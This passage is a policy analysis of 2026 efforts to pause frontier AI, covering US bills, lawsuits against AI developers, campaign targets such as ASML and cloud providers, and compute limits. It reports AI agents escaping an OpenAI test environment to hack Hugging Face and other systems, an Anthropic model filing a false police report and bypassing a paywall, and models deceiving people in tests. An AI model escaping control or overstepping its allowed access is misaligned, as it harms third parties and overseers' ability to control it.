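| Heaviest penalties | 20 years in prison; closure of the company | 10 years in prison; $10 million a day |
| Other countries | Seek agreements and use export controls | No provision |

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the ban. An early summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. The introduced text covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

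Much would depend on which humans the regulator used for the comparison. Today's best models may already beat an average adult at most written tasks, but they do not beat the best specialist in every field. The second part of the definition is also hard to test, because nobody can safely let a system try. To address this, Casar would also ban "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons, Roll Call reported. Current models can deceive people in some tests, so the ban, read strictly, might outlaw products already on sale.

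The pause would begin immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The president appoints the staff and so would have a great deal of power over the pause. A president who disliked it could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules, while one who wanted it to continue could leave the posts empty.

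The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts more duties on bigger companies. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and disclose a critical safety incident to the government within 72 hours. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and has revenue above $50 million must also publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also let a licensed private organisation assess its safety at least every six months. This last duty covers models that the developer uses only internally.

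Those assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a small chance of killing thousands of people could pass if its expected medical or economic benefits were large enough. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the arrangement because assessors can change their methods as the technology changes, without waiting for Congress to amend a statute. However, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the companies would still make the first decision to release a risky model.

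The bill's strongest clause would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Such an order would be binding, but temporary and aimed at a particular model. No other federal official, "including the President", could restrict a model on those grounds by any other means. If the Commerce Department had justified its June export controls on Anthropic's models by citing an imminent catastrophic risk, this clause would have made them unenforceable.

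The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold and not be covered.

### What FRONTIER would do to state laws

The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as examples of what this clause targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws, such as those against fraud.

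For most developers, the federal rules would be tougher than the state ones. The federal penalty would be $1 million for each day a violation continued, and state attorneys general could sue to collect it. The sponsors also argue that one standard would be clearer, and Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

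The bill's timing is a bigger problem. If it became law on 1 March 2027, state rules would lose force that day, only two months after New York's law took effect. Large developers would not have to publish federal safety plans until March 2028, and the largest would not need a private assessor until at least late summer that year. The June draft limited preemption to three years, but the July version has no end date. Congress could avoid a gap in oversight by leaving state laws in force until the assessors had started work.

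### What each bill needs to become law

Neither bill has much time left. In September, FRONTIER was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then dies. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, but the bills must start again in committee.

The new Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a final vote. The president can veto a bill that passes both houses, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. In the House that means 290 votes if every member votes, so even after gaining more than 40 seats, Democrats would need dozens of Republican votes.

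The Sanders–Casar bill has almost no chance of clearing those hurdles before 2029. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even some groups worried about superintelligence have held back from supporting the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several AI company employees support the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff. Its most realistic use is in the next presidential campaign, when groups such as Irreplaceable can ask each candidate whether they would sign it.

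FRONTIER has sponsors in both parties, but its preemption clause will be harder to pass in a Democratic House. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, DLA Piper reports. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, although industry, civil society and labour groups all had objections. By December, the main frontier AI bills under discussion no longer overrode stronger state laws.

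Dropping preemption may win Democratic votes but lose the president's signature. Trump has tried to get rid of state AI laws since 2025, and a bill that kept them would give him little he wants. FRONTIER would also limit his freedom to restrict models on his own authority, as his administration did in June. A compromise would probably have to offer him limited preemption in return for strong emergency powers and assessments that begin on time. Democrats could attach such a deal to a defence or spending bill, which is harder for a president to veto, but they would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

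## The November 2026 lawsuit to halt frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterm elections, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. They asked the court to order a halt to frontier AI development, which Congress was very unlikely to do. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund (part of the campaign behind the October walkout), the consumer group Public Citizen, the children's online safety group Heat Initiative, and The Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

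The nonprofits want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced ones of 12 November, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026; EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). Today's versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could stay on sale. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) describes the aim as a freeze until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place, so the groups are publicly asking for a pause.

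The Alliance for Secure AI had declined to back the Sanders–Casar bill in September because it wanted something more measured. A freeze at today's level is milder than a permanent ban with prison sentences, but its immediate effect on the five companies would be much the same.

### How a law on business practices could reach AI research

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The word "unlawful" lets a claimant sue over a violation of almost any other law. For instance, if a restaurant cuts costs by ignoring the hygiene code, a rival that loses customers can sue for unfair competition, even if only inspectors can enforce the code itself. A private claimant who wins can get an injunction and the return of money the defendant took, but not damages.

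The borrowing is often straightforward. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the California Attorney General accuses a group of distributing computer code for 3D-printed guns, and relies on sections of the Civil Code that deal with such code. Lawyers suing OpenAI have had to be more inventive. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a claim that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence, and calls the theories in that case untested.

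Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the four nonprofits object to. One concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the groups define as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains.

| Practice the groups call unlawful | A difficulty in proving it |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems | No statute forbids it |
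| Developing AGI or superintelligence | No statute forbids it, and definitions differ |
| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | Nobody can measure the risk precisely |
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | The best-known attack came from models in testing, not on sale |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | The same attack is the main example |

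The groups rely mainly on public nuisance law to connect these practices. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, including anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property. The groups' allegations follow that definition closely. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

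Nuisance law can apply to products as well as to factory smoke. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was dangerous, and they later agreed to pay $305 million. That money was for removing paint already on the walls, whereas the AI groups want to prevent harm that mostly has not happened yet.

They can also argue that the practices are "unfair" even if no other law forbids them. Under one test that California courts use, the judge weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. The judge would then have to consider AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and the companies would have plenty of evidence of the benefits.

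### What the incidents and the warnings prove

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July break-in, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. OpenAI did not notice for days. The groups then cite four later incidents, along with reports that companies were investigating thousands more. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

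| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI has acknowledged it, and Hugging Face published its own findings |
| OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government health database and tried to hack a university library in New Mexico | News reports that the groups cite |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report | Officials' account, in a news report that the groups cite |
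| An Anthropic model got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts | A news report that the groups cite |
| No reliable method exists to control these systems | An allegation that no court has tested |
| More capable systems could kill everyone | Predictions, some of them by the companies' own leaders |

All five incidents involve OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX can fairly object that they were not responsible for any of them, because a judge will not usually restrain one company for another's conduct.

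The predictions come largely from the defendants. Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Google DeepMind warned in a paper that AGI could arrive by 2030 and do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity". Courts generally allow claimants to use a defendant's statements against it, so the companies will find it awkward to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

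Some of the quotations are weak evidence because it is doubtful that they count as company statements. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but he said it before he and others founded OpenAI that December. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, long before SpaceX had an AI business. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is much better evidence, because a company that misleads investors in such a filing breaks the law. Two days before the groups sued, Anthropic told investors in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

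A company's warning about a future system is not an admission that its current systems are illegal. Companies could also present such warnings as a sign that they take safety seriously.

### Have the groups lost money?

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from car repair shops and other small businesses. That year, voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models.

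The California Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind in 2023. A doctors' association had spent staff time helping its members respond to a policy of the insurer Aetna, and the court counted that time as a loss because it was not spent preparing the lawsuit. That precedent gives the groups a good chance of establishing standing. Heat Initiative and Public Citizen seem best placed because their staff had plenty of other work they could have been doing. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI, so it will find it harder to argue that this work diverted its staff from something else.

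As a second objection, the companies can argue that the groups are using the Unfair Competition Law to avoid a requirement that applies in ordinary nuisance cases. In those cases, a private claimant must have suffered a special injury that the rest of the public did not.

### Present violations and future dangers

The law lets a judge stop a business that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, so the groups don't have to wait for a disaster. But they must show that the practice is unlawful and likely to happen or continue. For hacking, the July attack and the later incidents are reasonable initial evidence. OpenAI can argue that it paused training its most capable models in the autumn, though the groups can respond that it alone decides when to resume.

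The harder problem is justifying a halt as the remedy for the violation. If OpenAI tested dangerous models in a leaky environment, the obvious order would require a more secure one. To win a halt, the groups have to convince a judge that no lesser order would work. Their best argument is that developers do not understand their models well enough to predict what a stronger one will do, so a test environment that contains today's models may not contain the next.

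Hetzscholdt finds much of their evidence persuasive but thinks they treat incomplete understanding as an inability to control. He points out that society also permits aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty. But regulators have to approve a new airliner or drug before it goes on sale, and no American statute requires the same for AI models, so his comparison supports licensing better than it supports the companies.

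The companies' strongest argument may be that California's elected officials have already made this decision. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, they settled for the disclosure and reporting rules in SB 53. A court-ordered freeze would go well beyond either bill. In response, the groups can cite a 1999 ruling in which the state's supreme court said that another law protects a practice only if it permits the practice, not if it merely fails to forbid it.

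### Free speech and federal law

Companies can argue that code and research are expression, and that an order against deploying a model stops them from publishing. The groups would answer that the order concerns what a machine can do, not the opinions it expresses. A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in 2001, when it treated code for copying DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it because of what the code did. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida also declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties settled before a higher court could consider the question.

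Federal preemption is currently a weaker defence because Congress has passed no law that overrides California's. The companies might instead argue that a freeze would interfere with foreign policy by helping China. In 2003 the US Supreme Court blocked a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with agreements the president had made with European governments. But that law dealt specifically with a diplomatic issue, whereas the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business in the state.

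Congress could still intervene before the case ends. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preserve states' general laws, but lawyers would argue over whether courts could still use those laws to order a halt to AI development.

### Could a judge write and supervise the order?

In the Shell case, Dutch appeal judges found no agreed figure for how much one company should cut its emissions. The AI groups avoid that difficulty by choosing a date instead of a number. Each company's limit would be its best system on 12 November.

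Enforcing a limit on capability would require someone to measure it. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at law, or equally able but ten times cheaper to run, which would let a company use many more copies. The baseline is also unclear. If "most advanced systems" includes unreleased models, the court would have to inspect secret systems to determine the limit. If each company has its own limit, the order would preserve the leader's advantage over its rivals.

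The restriction on AI-directed research may be even easier to evade, because a company could have an employee approve each experiment an AI system proposes and then say a human was in charge. A limit on the size of training runs would be simpler to check, despite its weaknesses.

Judges have supervised complicated orders before. Harold Greene, a federal judge in Washington, oversaw the break-up of the telephone company AT&T for more than a decade, but he had the Justice Department's help and AT&T had agreed to the break-up. California courts can refuse an unfair competition claim that would turn them into regulators. One judge there refused to decide whether nursing homes employed enough nurses, a far easier task than ranking AI models, and in 2007 an appeals court upheld the refusal because checking nurse staffing was the health department's job.

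Another problem is that a trial could take years, while companies release new models every few months. The groups could ask for a preliminary injunction to freeze development until the trial. But California requires private claimants who get one to guarantee the defendants' resulting losses, up to a sum the judge sets, in case they later lose the lawsuit. For companies of this size, those losses could quickly exceed everything the four groups own.

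A complete halt therefore seems very unlikely. The groups have a better chance of getting past the first attempt to dismiss the case, and perhaps of winning a narrower order on how companies test their agents.

### The first weeks

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no formal response and no ruling by 13 November. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the papers, so even if the groups delivered the papers on the first day, no response was due before mid-December.

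The companies have the same 30 days to try to move the case to federal court. Several of the defendants are based in California, so the companies can't easily do this on the ground that the parties come from different states. They would have to show that the case depends on federal law. Moving the case might not help them, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation cannot get standing just by spending money to oppose something. A federal judge who found that the groups lacked standing for that reason would have to send the case back to San Francisco.

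On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit against OpenAI in the same court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also combines claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

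Bonta's case is easier to prove than the nonprofits'. He accuses OpenAI of promising the public secure, closely monitored tests and then failing to provide them. A court can decide that without predicting a global catastrophe. As a public official, he also doesn't have to show that he lost money or promise to cover OpenAI's losses. But he praises AI's potential and wants OpenAI to develop it safely, so even a complete victory might leave the company free to build more capable models.

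### What other AI lawsuits have asked for

Most people who sue AI companies want compensation for something that has already happened. Families have brought wrongful-death claims, authors have sued over pirated books, and one woman accused OpenAI of feeding her stalker's delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. New Jersey Globe's *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions* reports that Platkin's own firm represents a user whom ChatGPT allegedly drove to delusions. These claimants can identify a victim and a loss, so they face fewer of the obstacles above.

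| Case | Main aim | Position in the latest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits v. five developers | No more capable systems | No response or ruling by 13 November 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | Safer testing, penalties | Filed on 16 November 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight | Request pending in mid-November 2026 |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Penalties; no self-improving models unless aligned with human values | Filed in October 2026 |
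| AI users v. four developers | End an alleged agreement to slow down | Filed in September 2026 |
| Authors v. Anthropic | Compensation for pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement |
| Garcia v. Character.AI and Google | Damages for a teenager's death | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |

These settlements can be large without slowing development. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026), and went on training models. Claims over deaths have changed products more directly. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots while it was fighting such claims, and OpenAI announced parental controls within days of a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine. Those changes protect children but do little about loss of control over AI.

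Elon Musk sued to stop OpenAI from becoming an ordinary profit-seeking business, arguing that its founders had promised to run it as a charity. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the change while the case continued, and OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, before any trial. The AI development that the four nonprofits want to halt could likewise go ahead if they have to wait years for a verdict.

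Florida has come closest to what the nonprofits want. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, one of the most significant actions of its kind by a state so far, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). He went much further on 28 September, asking a court in rural Highlands County for a temporary injunction, WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT. Uthmeier is a Republican, so the demand for a court-ordered limit does not come only from the left.

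At least one group of claimants objects to a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition after company leaders publicly agreed to "pace the frontier". The companies could therefore face one claim for slowing down together and another for refusing to. A court order to slow down would resolve this conflict, because antitrust law punishes agreements between rivals, not compliance with a court order. A private settlement in which all five promised to slow down would be riskier.

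### What a losing case can win

*The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) compares the claims against chatbot makers with those against cigarette companies. Smokers lost nearly every case for forty years. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but a higher court overturned the verdict and the family eventually dropped the case. Their lawyers had forced the companies to hand over internal documents, which helped later claimants. In 1998 the industry agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to limit its advertising, but it still sells cigarettes.

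Internal documents may be the most valuable thing the AI groups can realistically get. Plaintiffs in California can request them soon after serving the complaint, although the companies can ask the judge to postpone this until she decides whether the case may proceed. Records of failed safety tests, or of employees' objections to a release, would be useful to legislators even if the lawsuit failed. But the judge could keep much of this material confidential, especially details that would help hackers or competitors.

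A lawsuit can affect a company before any ruling. After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. The timing suggests the request contributed, but OpenAI was also dealing with the July break-in, and Altman had already called for slower development.

The case also brought the nonprofits publicity. The Associated Press and Reuters both covered it, and it got far more attention than StopAI's blockade trial. Litigation may also make companies more willing to accept legislation, because a firm facing suits from ten states, each asking for a different order, has good reason to want one national rule. OpenAI responded to Florida by saying that policies should "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company".

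### What it can cost

A trial judge's decision against the groups would bind nobody else. The danger is losing on appeal, because a published decision by a California appeal court binds every trial court in the state. Bonta's case could continue unaffected if the appeal judges ruled only that these nonprofits had not lost money, but he would lose one of his two main claims if they ruled that building AI cannot be a public nuisance.

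The worst result would be a ruling that developing an AI model is protected speech. California's legislature could respond to most other defeats by passing a clearer statute, but neither it nor Congress can overturn a constitutional ruling with an ordinary law. The companies could use the decision to challenge licensing or a pause that lawmakers had approved. The groups may therefore do better to settle for a narrow order than to take the free speech question to a higher court with a demand this broad.

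Using executives' warnings as evidence also gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence, which could deprive campaigners of statements they have relied on to persuade the public. Companies that sell shares still have to disclose serious risks to investors, but a paragraph in a securities filing attracts much less attention than a chief executive saying on television that his product might kill everyone.

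## Choosing targets: how AI differs from a single power plant

The four nonprofits had to sue five companies at once, because a halt at one would have left the others free to continue. Opponents of the Wyhl reactor had only one company to stop and knew which site to occupy. AI campaigners lack these advantages and several others.

### A reactor, a seed and a model

| | Nuclear reactor | GM crops | Frontier AI |
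|---|---|---|---|
| Places to block | One site | Millions of farms, but few supermarket chains | Dozens of large data centres, perhaps three chip factories |
| Displacement after a block | Slow, since a new site needs new permits | Easy, since farmers elsewhere keep planting | Easy between companies, slower between sites |
| Visible local harm | Cooling towers, fear of an accident | Very little | Noise and bills near data centres, none from the model itself |
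| Permits needed | To build and to operate | For each variety, in the EU | For data centres, but in most countries not for models |
| People with standing | Neighbours | Growers, seed companies, governments | Mainly people who have already lost something |
| Restarting after a stop | Difficult and expensive | Possible the next season | Possible almost at once, if the chips and staff remain |

A crowd like the one that stopped the machines at Wyhl could occupy one data centre, but the company could move its work to another. AI campaigners therefore need a law that covers every site, or control over something all the sites depend on, most obviously chips. Scher (2025) estimated in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories worldwide make the processors for AI chips, but called the figure speculative.

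A campaign's threats are less frightening when the work it opposes can move elsewhere. When the planned reactor moved from Breisach to Wyhl, it needed new permits, which gave opponents another chance to stop it. AI work can move between companies without any such delay. If OpenAI stopped training new models, its customers could switch to Google, and some of its researchers might follow.

Visible local harm, such as fog over vineyards or noise from a data centre, brings in people who would never join a campaign about technology. The AI model itself does not harm any particular neighbourhood, so the people most frightened of it have no affected local community to organise.

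A power plant permit gives opponents a decision to delay or challenge in court, and people who live near the site usually have standing to challenge it. Even a lax AI licensing law would therefore be more valuable to campaigners than its initial rules might suggest, because it would create official decisions they could contest later, although the law would also have to say who may appeal.

A reactor blocked before it opens tends to stay closed, because its owner loses the staff, the financing and eventually the need for it. An AI developer under a pause keeps its chips and code, so it could resume work the day the pause ended, and campaigners would have to defend the limit every year.

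Releasing a model, by contrast, can be permanent. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody can recall the copies. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A government that waits to see what a new model can do may have less than half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

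### Whom to press

| Target | Who can press it | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Governments, courts, their own staff | Their own new models |
| Chip designers and factories | Governments, mainly in Washington and Taipei | The supply of new chips |
| ASML, which makes chip-printing machines | The Dutch and US governments | New chip factories, and repairs to existing ones |
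| Cloud providers | Town councils, staff, large customers | A developer's access to computers |
| Staff | Colleagues and professional bodies | Projects that need scarce skills |
| Investors | Pension savers, financial regulators | Money for the next data centre |
| Insurers | Regulators, other insurers | Projects that cannot go ahead uninsured |
| Customers | Campaigners, employers, public bodies | Some of a developer's income |

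Campaigners have mostly targeted developers and governments. PauseAI lists protests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and ASML, and many more at ministries and summits, but none at an investor or an insurer. Developers have responded mainly to people who could compel them. OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida asked a court to intervene, whereas Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic got no reply. A developer can answer any request to stop by saying that its rivals would continue.

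Nvidia supplies chips to nearly all of those rivals, although Google also designs its own. Nvidia has followed US export controls since 2022, but it designed slower chips that it could still legally sell to China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let it sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese buyers. Nvidia is therefore a poor target for a petition but a good one for a government willing to write strict rules and keep them.

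#### The protest over ASML

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest chip patterns. On 13 December 2025 about 25 people joined a PauseAI protest in Amsterdam. They wanted the Dutch government to let ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept independent checks and demand the same of their own business customers. The condition would pass down the supply chain through TSMC and Nvidia to companies such as OpenAI.

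The supermarket campaign against GM food succeeded because supermarkets could switch to non-GM soya, whereas PauseAI's plan depends on TSMC having no other supplier that can replace ASML.

ASML responds to governments. It has never shipped an EUV machine to China, largely because Washington pressed the Dutch government to refuse permission. Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026) reports that Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has complained that Europe should have protected the company better from American political interference. ASML's staff may have some influence too. In June 2026 they threatened to boycott a company conference because ASML had invited Elon Musk to speak, according to *ASML staff threaten boycott over Elon Musk invitation* (Gore-Langton, 2026). But dropping a customer would be much harder for ASML than cancelling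 a speaker, and there is no public sign that the company or the Dutch government has adopted PauseAI's conditions.

PauseAI also overstates its case when it claims that the entire AI industry would pause if ASML did. Chip factories would keep the machines they have, and data centres would keep their chips. ASML could have a faster effect by withholding repairs, or by using the remote shutdown that PauseAI says ASML has installed. But the machines also make chips for phones and laptops, so a shutdown would hurt many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

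China is trying to make its own chip machines. ASML's shares fell in July 2026 after a report that China would start large-scale production of an older type, which uses deep ultraviolet light (NL Times, *ASML stocks fall after reports of China producing advanced chip machines*, 2026). Factories can make fairly advanced chips with these machines by printing a layer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips. ASML still has a monopoly on EUV machines, but that monopoly may matter less in ten years, if a campaign takes that long to win over the Dutch government.

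#### Cloud providers and staff

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent computers to AI developers, and their data centres are much easier to protest at than a supply chain. *Hundreds of Protestors Bust Into Construction Site to Stop Microsoft Data Center* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that hundreds of people demonstrated at Microsoft's unfinished campus in Amsterdam in November 2026. The turnout was many times that of the ASML protest in the same city eleven months earlier.

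Cloud providers sometimes drop customers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft employees had protested for months. Microsoft would find it much harder to drop OpenAI because it owns a large stake in the company. Amazon and Google have similarly invested in Anthropic.

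Employees have won larger concessions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google did not renew it. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The OpenAI case should worry campaigners, because the staff used their power to restore a chief executive who wanted to build quickly, and their shares were worth more if the company kept growing. Staff power may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the research, because a company can then lose more researchers without stopping work.

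#### Investors, insurers and customers

Investors could refuse to pay for the next generation of data centres. Shareholder votes are a weaker tool, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and Google's founders control most of the votes at Alphabet, its parent company. Share prices can fall when campaigners sue, as those of some fossil fuel producers did. There is no well-documented case of investors persuading a leading AI developer to slow down for safety.

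In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Losing cover will not stop a company that can afford to operate without it, unless a law or a lender requires insurance. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent. In the 1950s private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor disaster. In response, the US Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 and promised government money above what insurers would pay, and companies then built the reactors.

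Developers listen to customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, but restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. But those customers wanted more AI, not less. A boycott of one chatbot tends to send people to another, whereas British shoppers who avoided GM soya bought food without it. Public bodies and large employers might achieve more by writing safety conditions into their contracts, since a developer would have to meet them to keep the business.

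Staff, investors and customers have changed particular contracts and products, but only a government can impose the same limit on every developer in its territory. Pressuring these groups is most useful when no government is willing to act, or when it helps persuade one to act.

### Why a limit on computing power weakens

Many proposals would limit the computation used in training, because chips can be counted. Better algorithms and data weaken such a limit every year. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 9,000 chips running for three months. If efficiency triples every year, training the same model in three months will take 3,000 chips a year from now and 1,000 chips two years from now. A rule that bans only clusters of 9,000 or more chips would by then let a developer train about nine such models at once, or one model with about nine times the computation a dangerous model needs.

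*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They examined language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their margin of error was 5 to 14 months, which makes a large difference after a few years.

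| Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 5,000 | 2,800 | 860 |
| 8 months | About 3 times | 3,000 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1,700 | 320 | 11 |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of typical progress. Regulators might get no warning of the next such invention.

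The simplest answer is to lower the limit. At the threefold rate, officials would have to cut it by two-thirds every year to keep the same models out of reach. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let them raise it but not lower it. Even a falling limit would eventually reach hardware that nobody can monitor. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of chips equivalent to 16 or fewer Nvidia H100s unmonitored. After a little under six years at the threefold rate, 16 chips could do work that had required 9,000.

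Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better AI algorithms. They dislike this part of their plan, but they think limiting only chips would lead developers to make progress through algorithms instead. Governments would ban work that advances general AI towards superintelligence, while allowing work on narrow systems such as those for self-driving cars. Developers of medium-sized models could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

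A limit on chips might slow the rate of improvement even without a ban on research, because engineers discover better methods partly by running large experiments. No one knows how much it would slow. Unlike a limit on chips, a research ban would restrict what thousands of scientists may study, and in the United States it would face a constitutional challenge over free speech.

### If one country stops

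The usual objection to a national pause is that it lets a rival take the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". How soon China would benefit depends on how far behind it is.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model from June was about as capable overall as one OpenAI had released the previous December. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, told the Commerce Department that the gap might be only three to six months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models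 may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might have been as wide as nine months by late November.

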